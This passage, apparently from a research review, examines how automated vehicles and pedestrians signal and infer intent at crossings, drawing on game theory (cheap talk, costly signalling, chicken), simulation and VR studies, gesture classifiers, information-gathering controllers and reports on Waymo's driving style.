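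"I will not yield" is also self-committing, since a driver whose threat works will want to go. But it is easier to bluff. A driver who would stop if the pedestrian stepped out still gains four seconds if she believes that he wouldn't. The threat therefore tells her mainly that he would like to go first, which she could have guessed. (A driver who had firmly decided to wait would gain nothing from the threat, but most drivers' plans depend on what the pedestrian does.)

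Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, tested cheap talk with students who played for small cash prizes against changing partners. In textbook chicken, the announcements revealed very little: players yielded 62% of the time after announcing that they would, and 57% of the time after announcing that they wouldn't. In another game, where both players did best by cooperating, 89% of announcements were true. The crossing probably lies between the two games, because the parties disagree about who should go first but both want to avoid a deadlock.

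#### Where a promise to yield fails

Incentives discourage lies, but they don't prevent mistakes or the kinds of faults that researchers staged in simulators. With the numbers in the table, the pedestrian should go only if the chance that the driver also goes is below about 1 in 1,700. An honest driver who misjudges the distance once in 1,000 times wouldn't meet that standard. The pedestrian therefore has to check "I will yield", even though it is hard to fake. If she believes a false "I will not yield", she loses only a few seconds, so she can safely act on that signal despite how easy it is to fake.

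Sincere promises can also conflict. When two drivers wave each other through, neither learns who should go. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping to the same side. They point out that a rigid convention can work better than talk in such cases, which is a good argument for priority rules at junctions.

A signal also needs a meaning that both sides know. In theory, a receiver can always treat cheap talk as noise, and a sender whom everybody ignores has no reason to send anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. A new light band has no usual meaning, so pedestrians can reasonably ignore it until enough vehicles have used it consistently.

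Eye contact is similarly limited because it can show that someone is paying attention without settling who should give way. In *Natural-Language "Cheap Talk" Enables Coordination on a Social-Dilemma Game*, Jeffreys reports that players of a chicken-like game coordinated efficiently when they could talk, but poorly when they could only look at each other.

### Signals between selfish drivers

*Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users* (Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling, 2024) tests whether signals can help drivers who have no shared goal. Its simulation has two cars and no pedestrians. One driver wants to move into a lane where another car is approaching. The driver in that lane acts first, either making room or speeding up to close the gap, and the joining driver then moves in or waits. Each driver's payoff depends on comfort, speed and the distance between the cars,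 with a penalty for crashing. The joining driver also loses payoff by waiting.

The joining driver doesn't know whether a driver in the main lane is paying attention and, if so, whether he is cooperative or punitive. A quarter of the drivers in the main lane are distracted and carry on for several seconds as if nobody had cut in. A punitive driver tailgates anyone who joins against his wishes. The joining driver estimates the chance of each possibility, updates these estimates with Bayes' rule after seeing a signal, and uses them to choose what to do.

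In about 97% of encounters, the two drivers' choices matched. The joining driver either moved into a gap the other had made or waited when the other closed it. These correspond to the two outcomes in the game of chicken where one player goes and the other waits. Mismatches were much worse for both drivers, with an average payoff of −6.01, compared with −0.83 for matches.

Bitar and colleagues compared three conditions: no communication, a joining driver who also read the other car's acceleration, and explicit signals such as eye contact and gestures. Communication raised the average payoff for both sender and receiver. Reading acceleration accounted for most of the improvement when the drivers knew each other's preferences, such as how hard the other was comfortable braking, but explicit signals added more when they didn't. This fits the idea that people need explicit signals mainly when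 movement leaves them unsure.

The safety results are less clear. Among drivers who didn't know each other's preferences, crashes fell by 36% with full communication, but near misses rose by 17%. Bitar and colleagues suggest that signals encouraged drivers to take more small risks and fewer catastrophic ones. However, the published averages imply that crashes fell from only 14 to 9 and near misses rose from 63 to about 74, so chance could explain both changes. (The paper gives 30,000 encounters per condition, but its percentages fit 10,000.)

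The larger problem is that the simulated drivers don't choose whether to be honest. The researchers fixed the chance of a friendly gesture at 80% for cooperative drivers and 20% for punitive ones, and the chance of a threatening gesture at 10% and 80%. A joining driver who initially thinks the other driver is equally likely to be either type can therefore be 80% sure after a friendly gesture that the other driver is cooperative. The simulation shows that selfish drivers benefit when signals are mostly honest, but it doesn't show that they would send honest signals themselves.

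Farrell and Rabin's tests suggest that, if drivers could choose their gestures, friendly ones would be more likely to stay honest than threatening ones. A punitive driver has little reason to fake friendliness, because it would invite the other car to cut in, but a cooperative driver who would rather keep his place has a reason to fake a threat.

### Why braking is easier to believe than a light

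Braking is a believable signal of yielding because it delays the driver. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes to a stop at 3 metres per second squared, then accelerates back to its old speed at 2 metres per second squared, loses about four seconds, plus however long it stands still. A driver who wanted to go first would have to give up part of his lead to pretend to yield. Economists call this costly signalling. An action is evidence of a person's intentions if people with other intentions wouldn't accept the loss needed to imitate it.

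Braking also makes the pedestrian safer, even if the driver then decides not to yield. Suppose the car is 20 metres away and would arrive in 2 seconds. The driver slows to 5 metres per second, then changes his mind and holds that speed. The car arrives after about 3.2 seconds instead of 2, and once it has slowed it needs about 4 metres to stop instead of 17. If he had only switched on a light and then changed his mind, the car would still arrive in 2 seconds.

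The strength of this evidence depends on how much the driver gives up. A driver who lifts off the accelerator early gives up almost nothing, so the action reveals little. Even hard braking doesn't show whom the car is stopping for.

A light can help here because it can come on before the braking is visible and can have a more specific meaning. It is also easier to believe once the car has slowed. A driver who has already given up several seconds wants the pedestrian to cross promptly so the car can leave. Their interests now largely agree, which is the situation where cheap talk works best.

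A car's yielding light needs to agree with its movement, though. In Duffy and Feltovich's *Words, Deeds and Lies*, players saw what a partner announced and what that partner had done in the previous round. Outcomes improved when the announcement and the earlier action matched, and got worse when they conflicted. The partner had played that earlier round with someone else, so the action is closer to a reputation than to braking, but a yielding light on a car that isn't slowing creates the same kind of conflict.

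A front brake light, like the ones Monzel and colleagues fitted to airport vehicles, avoids the problem. The driver can't turn it on without slowing down, so it isn't really cheap talk. But it can't give any warning before the braking starts.

### Will pedestrians exploit vehicles that always yield?

A fully reliable promise to yield can also put the vehicle at a disadvantage. If the driver in the table always waits, the pedestrian should always go, and the car loses four seconds every time. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that this will happen in cities full of automated cars. He argues that pedestrians now give way even where they have priority, because a driver may be drunk or inattentive. Once they know a car will see them and obey the law, they can cross "with impunity" wherever it has room to stop. He expects driving in dense centres to become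 slow, and he expects planners to either fence pedestrians in or give them more of the street.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models jaywalking as a game in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then brakes or keeps going. The pedestrian chooses her move by working backwards from the car's response. If she knows that the car's best response to someone in the road is to brake, she should step out, and she doesn't need to signal first. A "not yielding" display won't stop her, because she knows that the car will yield if it has to.

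*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a vehicle and a pedestrian approaching the same point in small steps, each choosing at every step to go slowly or fast. If position is their only way to signal intent, optimal play for both must include some chance of a collision. The vehicle's threat to keep going can deter the pedestrian only if the vehicle would sometimes carry it out. In the table above, the pedestrian would wait if the driver kept going just over once in 1,700 times.

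Regulators are very unlikely to approve a car programmed to do this. Fox and colleagues propose other kinds of signalling and control to reduce the risk. A near miss could also deter people without any contact, because they may dislike a vehicle coming very close to them.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried the model with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to slow them down too. The vehicle chose between full and half speed according to the game. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. They became more likely to give way as they got closer, roughly as the model predicts. However, the best fit implied that avoiding a "collision", which in the model includes coming uncomfortably close, was worth only three seconds of delay to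 them. Nobody had much to fear from a vehicle that slow, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary traffic.

The three emergency stops may be the most informative events. Participants knew that a passenger could cut the motors at any time. The people involved in the stops said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Millard-Ball predicts this behaviour, although it happened in only three of 540 crossings.

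On ordinary streets, the risk of being hit can deter pedestrians from stepping in front of a car, even one programmed to yield. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can't stop for someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. Most cars also still have human drivers, and many pedestrians don't notice when a car has none. Pedestrians should therefore find it easiest to exploit driverless cars where traffic is slow and those cars are common and recognisable, as in parts of San Francisco.

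#### What happened in San Francisco

Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes how Waymo's cars used to be very polite, waiting when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, but later became impatient with pedestrians and began to bend traffic laws. Waymo confirmed the change, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). In an excerpt from Bindley's article on Human Progress, Waymo's Chris Ludwick says the cars had to become "confidently assertive" to operate at scale in San Francisco, because overly passive cars are disruptive.

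This suggests that yielding too readily had a drawback. It is weaker evidence that pedestrians exploited the cars' caution, since a hesitant car can also get stuck behind a delivery van, and the reports don't include a count of how often people stepped out because they expected a Waymo to stop.

Assertive driving may also make a car's intentions harder to trust. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises both a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and company data showing fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a San Francisco crosswalk and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while the company said it wouldn't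 have hit her. Both may be sincere, since the car's software may have planned the stop well in advance, while the father could judge only by the car's movement.

### Reputation, law and liability

Unlike two strangers who meet once at a crossing, a taxi fleet has a reputation to protect, because the same pedestrians meet its cars repeatedly and the cars all run similar software. If one car signals that it will yield and then drives on, people who hear about it may stop trusting the others. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with the game of chicken, a player's previous move matched the next one 67% of the time, while announcements were true only 54% of the time. Past behaviour can therefore be a better guide than a message when interests conflict.

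But a reputation for always yielding also makes a fleet easy to exploit. Pedestrians who learn to trust its yielding signal completely also learn that they can usually make its cars stop. The company could limit this exploitation by having its cars consistently yield where pedestrians have priority and go first where the cars have priority. Pedestrians would then have reason to believe both signals that the cars will yield and signals that they will go first, provided that the cars still braked for anyone who stepped out.

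Traffic law helps pedestrians judge some signals because it sets out in advance who must yield. A driver who must stop at a zebra crossing has less to gain from threatening not to, because the pedestrian knows the driver could be fined for carrying out the threat. Regulators can also act against a whole fleet. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* describes software recalls and investigations into crashes and traffic violations by Waymo's cars. It also reports that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than modern cars with driver assistance, and raises the question of whether assertive driving is compatible with that record.

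Liability should make it more expensive for companies to falsely signal that a car will yield. If a car displayed that it would yield and then hit someone, the company would presumably find it harder to blame the pedestrian, especially if the car had recorded what it displayed. This gives companies a reason to make the signal accurate, but also a reason to signal less, since a car without a yielding display can't falsely show that it will yield. Liability does little to discourage a false "I will not yield", because the pedestrian waits, the car passes, and nobody has an injury to sue over.

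## Can a vehicle find out what a pedestrian intends?

A car that stops for everyone near the kerb is slow and easy to exploit. To stop only for people who mean to cross, a car has to distinguish them from people waiting for a bus. Most displays are little help with this because they only send information.

A vehicle could find out what a pedestrian intends by watching her, by moving slightly to see how she responds, or by asking her outright. Engineers have worked mostly on watching, less on moving to prompt a response, and hardly at all on asking. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) argue that the vehicle should also consider how its own actions affect what people are unsure about.

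### Watching how someone moves

*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* describes a display that comes on only when the car and the pedestrian seem to disagree about who goes first. Its designers, most of them at Tongji University in Shanghai, start from the acceleration the pedestrian would need to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

a = 2(d − vT)/T²

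Here, d is her distance from that point, v is her speed and T is the time the car needs to get there. Suppose the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 7 metres per second, so T is about 2.9 seconds. A pedestrian who is 2 metres from the point and walking at 1.4 metres per second would have to decelerate at about 0.5 m/s² to arrive at the same time as the car, which suggests she will cross first. If she is standing still at the same spot, she would have to accelerate at about 0.5 m/s², which suggests she will wait.

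A classifier trained on 275 encounters that drones filmed at German intersections without traffic lights correctly identified who would go first at about 95% of the moments it classified. But who goes first doesn't always match what someone intends. A pedestrian who wanted to cross but let the car pass counts as having intended to wait. The classifier also uses only position and speed, so it can't distinguish someone about to step off the kerb from someone waiting for a bus.

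The system then calculates a cooperation score:

score = s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁)

The car's value, s₁, and the pedestrian's value, s₂, are each close to 1 if that road user seems likely to go first and close to 0 if they seem likely to wait. The score is about 0.9 when the values are 0.95 and 0.05, but only about 0.1 when both are 0.95. The display comes on when the score is below 0.9 and either both seem likely to go or both seem likely to wait.

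In virtual reality, 32 people crossed a two-lane street with an automated car in one lane and a human-driven car in the other. The researchers compared this display with one that always came on at 25 metres. When the automated car yielded, both displays read "WALK":

| Measure | No display | Display at 25 m | Display timed by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing initiation time, from first look at the car | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
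| Length of the whole encounter | 10.1 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Self-rated attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

People were faster with either display than with none. They varied so much that the difference in crossing initiation time between the two displays could easily be chance, but the evidence that the intent-timed display shortened the encounter is somewhat stronger. That display came on in all of these trials, so any advantage came from its timing, not from staying off when nobody needed it.

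When the car didn't yield, the intent-timed display showed the "DON'T WALK" message in only 17 of 32 trials. In that condition, people decided to wait after 2.2 seconds on average, compared with about 3 seconds in the other two.

The fixed-distance display seems to have distracted people. They rated their attention to the surroundings about a point lower with this display than with none, whether or not the car yielded. They also looked at the non-yielding car more often, 2.0 times on average instead of 1.6. The intent-timed display mostly avoided this problem.

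The safety results are less favourable than the researchers' summary suggests. They measured how many seconds apart the pedestrian and each car would have reached the point where their paths crossed. In the trials where the automated car didn't yield, these are the ranges for the middle half of the margins to the *human-driven* car:

- No display: 2 to 5 seconds
- Display at 25 metres: 1.4 to 3.8 seconds
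- Display timed by intent: 1.7 to 4.5 seconds

The intent-timed display did better than the fixed-distance one, but people probably had the most room with no display. For the automated car, margins were significantly smaller with the intent-timed display than with the fixed-distance one. The researchers attribute this to the intent-timed display showing fewer warnings.

The car in this experiment followed a script, so it used its estimate of the pedestrian's intent only to decide whether to turn on the display. The estimate would have to be much more reliable if the car also used it to decide whether to yield.

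#### Reading gestures

A pedestrian's gestures could give a vehicle information that position and speed don't. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, trained a program to sort video clips of pedestrians into "Stop", "Go", "Thank & Greet" and "No Gesture". The program represents each person as 17 points on the body, such as the wrists and shoulders, and calculates 76 features from them, including the height and speed of the hands.

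The classifier got 87% of the test clips right, but only 71% of the "Stop" gestures, which are probably the most important to get right. These percentages fit a test with 54 clips, 17 of them showing "Stop", so it probably classified 12 of those 17 correctly. Some stopping gestures involve repeated arm movements, so they look like a greeting or like waving a car on.

The conditions were also easier than on a street. Each clip showed only one person, and the researchers cut out the frames before and after the gesture. The clips came from an experiment in *Identifying hand gestures for pedestrian-driver communication* (Brand and Schmitz, 2025), which found that people gesture less expressively in real traffic than they did in the experiment.

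Because gestures are rare, even a low rate of false alarms would matter. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 pedestrians gesture, which is about the rate Lee and colleagues observed on ordinary streets. A program that detects 87% of these gestures and wrongly reports one for 2% of the other pedestrians would produce about 44 correct reports and 19 false ones.

### Moving to see who is there

A vehicle can't see a pedestrian who is hidden behind a parked bus. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, developed an active inference controller for this situation. They built on a model by Engström and colleagues in which a simulated driver slows down or moves over to see past a bus.

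For this controller, the epistemic value of a plan is the entropy of whether the car will see a pedestrian if it follows the plan. Suppose the controller estimates an 80% chance that someone is behind the bus. A plan that gives the car a full view behind the bus has an epistemic value of about 0.50, because the car will see a pedestrian with 80% probability. If the view stays blocked, the car is certain to see nobody, so the value is zero.

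Two additions make the controller more cautious. While the view is blocked, it doesn't count seeing nobody as evidence that nobody is there. It also plans for the possibility that a hidden pedestrian will suddenly rush forward, freeze or turn back.

Chen and colleagues compared it with three other controllers, averaging the results over 600 simulated runs:

| Controller | Runs ending in a collision | Average time to pass safely |
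|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to pedestrians it can see | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Slows to a fixed speed near the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Active inference | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The active inference controller was by far the safest and also the slowest. The controller trained by reinforcement learning mostly tried to get past the obstacle quickly, taking nearly the same path whenever the pedestrian appeared.

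The starting belief explains much of the low collision rate. All five types of test included a pedestrian, and the controller started out 80% sure that there was one. It collided in 29.3% of runs when it started at 20%, and in 75% when it started at zero. Most parked buses don't have someone about to run out from behind them, so a controller that always started at 80% would often slow down when no one was there. Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate vision system could estimate the starting belief from the scene, but they didn't test this.

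The published comparisons also don't show how much the search for information contributed, because none of them removes the epistemic value while keeping everything else the same. The controller finds out whether a pedestrian is there, then keeps enough distance to cope with several things she might do, but it doesn't estimate what she intends.

### Probing by movement

An attentive driver and a distracted one may behave identically until something happens in front of them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* that an automated car could test whether another driver is paying attention by edging towards their lane, braking slightly in front of them or inching into an intersection, and observing how they respond.

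The car chooses its movements to maximise

H(belief now) − H(belief after the response) + λ × (progress towards its own goals)

where H is entropy, as in the rule for when a prompt is worth its cost. The goals include avoiding collisions, and λ sets how much they count compared with information. For each movement it considers, the program predicts what an attentive driver and a distracted driver would do. It assumes that both act in their own interest but that the distracted driver gives less weight to avoiding a collision. A movement is informative if the two would respond differently.

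Inching forward can tell a car more about a driver than watching does. Suppose the car thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car stays where it is, an attentive driver has a 30% chance of slowing down in the next second, and a distracted one has a 20% chance. Watching for that second reduces entropy by less than 0.01 nats on average. If the car inches forward, the chances might be 80% and 20%, and the expected reduction is about 0.19 nats.

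Sadigh and colleagues tested the method with eight people in a driving simulator. The participants either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. The car estimated their state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched. Across both methods, the average estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, so the estimates were often still quite uncertain. When drivers were distracted, the car moved back into its lane, braked less or reversed to make room.

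A longer version by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that probing also improved efficiency. In some simulations the car reversed at an intersection to make the other driver go first. It did this because the program calculated how the other driver would respond, not because the researchers had programmed reversing as a signal.

#### Would it work on someone on foot?

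Both papers are about drivers, who have a car to protect them. Moving towards a pedestrian reduces her safety margin and may frighten her. The 2016 paper acknowledges that it did not test whether people would accept being probed.

Probing might also change the intention it is supposed to reveal. If a car creeps forward and the pedestrian steps back, she may never have meant to cross, or she may have meant to until the car moved. The car can now go, but her response doesn't show which was true. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's state stays the same throughout the encounter, though they acknowledge that probing might make a defensive driver more aggressive.

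Slowing down early would be a better way for a car to find out whether a pedestrian wants to cross. Someone who wants to cross may respond by stepping forward or looking up, while someone waiting for a bus probably won't. The car loses a little time but doesn't put the pedestrian at risk. An experiment could test whether a car identifies people who want to cross more accurately when it slows slightly than when it keeps its speed.

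### Moving in order to tell

Slowing down also shows the pedestrian that the car may yield. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that chooses the car's movements partly for what they communicate. The planner predicts how likely the pedestrian is to cross in response to each possible movement, then picks the movement with the least combined discomfort and delay for both parties.

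The prediction depends on how many seconds away the car is and how quickly that time is changing. For a car 30 metres away at a steady 10 metres per second, the formula gives about an 8% chance that the pedestrian will decide to cross at that moment. Braking evenly to stop right in front of her raises the chance only to about 11%, because the time until the car arrives still falls. To make its intention clear, the car has to brake harder at first, so that the time until it arrives starts to grow.

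In three simulated examples, the car approached at 10 metres per second:

- From 30 metres, it kept its speed, because yielding would have cost more than it gained.
- From 40 metres, it braked early and clearly enough for the pedestrian to cross.
- From 90 metres, it sped up slightly, because the planner expected her to cross well before it arrived.

The last choice depends heavily on the prediction that she will cross. If she doesn't cross as expected, the planner has to choose again when the car is closer. Amann and colleagues have tested the planner only in simulation. They also take it as given that the pedestrian wants to cross, so the planner helps the car show its own intention but not find out hers.

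### Asking outright

Designs in which the vehicle asks the pedestrian a question are hard to find. In most two-way designs, the pedestrian makes a request and the vehicle responds.

Some of these responses show only that the vehicle has noticed the pedestrian. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) describes AutonoMI, a concept in which the part of a light strip nearest the pedestrian lights up, and the light follows her as she crosses. In *I See Your Gesture* (Epke, Kooijman and De Winter, 2021), the virtual reality study with the "I SEE YOU" message, participants preferred two-way communication.

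The most complete system so far is probably the one in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues, 2026). A pedestrian wearing an augmented-reality headset says "Car, stop" or raises a palm. The system identifies the request and sends it to the vehicle, which decides whether it can safely comply. The headset then shows whether the vehicle has accepted or rejected the request.

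Clérigo and colleagues surveyed 124 people, mostly young and Portuguese, about which commands they would find suitable. Simple requests to stop or slow down scored highest. "Car, go around that" scored 4.3 out of 7, close to neutral, and some respondents objected that pedestrians shouldn't have to direct traffic. It could also be unclear whom a gesture was for. Four people matched the spoken command "go ahead" with a raised palm, and one respondent pointed out that it could be taken as telling a pedestrian to go.

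Recognising a spoken request took 0.37 to 0.44 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels about 4 metres. The researchers demonstrated the whole system outdoors, but measured speech recognition on computer-generated commands and didn't study how people crossed. If the system can't determine what someone meant, they recommend that it take no action or ask for clarification. Asking for clarification comes close to a vehicle asking a question, but it happens only after the pedestrian has spoken or gestured.

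#### Why vehicles don't ask

The pedestrian may not notice the question, or may not realise that the vehicle is automated. *It Must Be Gesturing Towards Me* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions the second problem, and few people in the hidden-driver studies noticed that the driver seemed to be missing. Several people at the kerb might give conflicting answers.

A pedestrian may not answer a vehicle's signal asking whether she intends to cross. The vehicle can't treat silence as a "no", because she might be looking at her phone and about to step out. It would have to slow down anyway, so the signal would save time only if she clearly answered that she wasn't crossing. If the vehicle misread her answer and kept its speed, it could hit her.

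A vehicle's question can also put pressure on a pedestrian. A display reading "Crossing?" could look like an invitation to step out or a demand to decide quickly. In *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024), participants disliked the car giving them commands. Two complained that there was "no negotiation", because the projection didn't respond when they signalled that they wanted to cross. The study recommends that vehicles recognise steps, gestures and gaze, and show how they have interpreted them. This would let a pedestrian correct the vehicle's mistake without having to answer a question.

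A pedestrian may not have decided whether to cross. Many people at the kerb will cross if the car stops and wait if it doesn't, so the answer to "Are you going to cross?" depends on what the car does. Showing that the car will yield and watching whether the pedestrian moves may be more useful than asking.

Asking is harder still because a moving car has to do it from far away. If a pedestrian needs two seconds to read the question and answer, and the system needs 0.4 seconds to recognise her answer, a car at 10 metres per second travels 24 metres before it can respond. It then needs about 17 metres to stop, so it would have to show the question from at least 41 metres away. A question is more practical once the car has stopped, as is a pedestrian's prompt to a driver. If the pedestrian still hasn't moved by then, she can prevent a deadlock by waving the car on.
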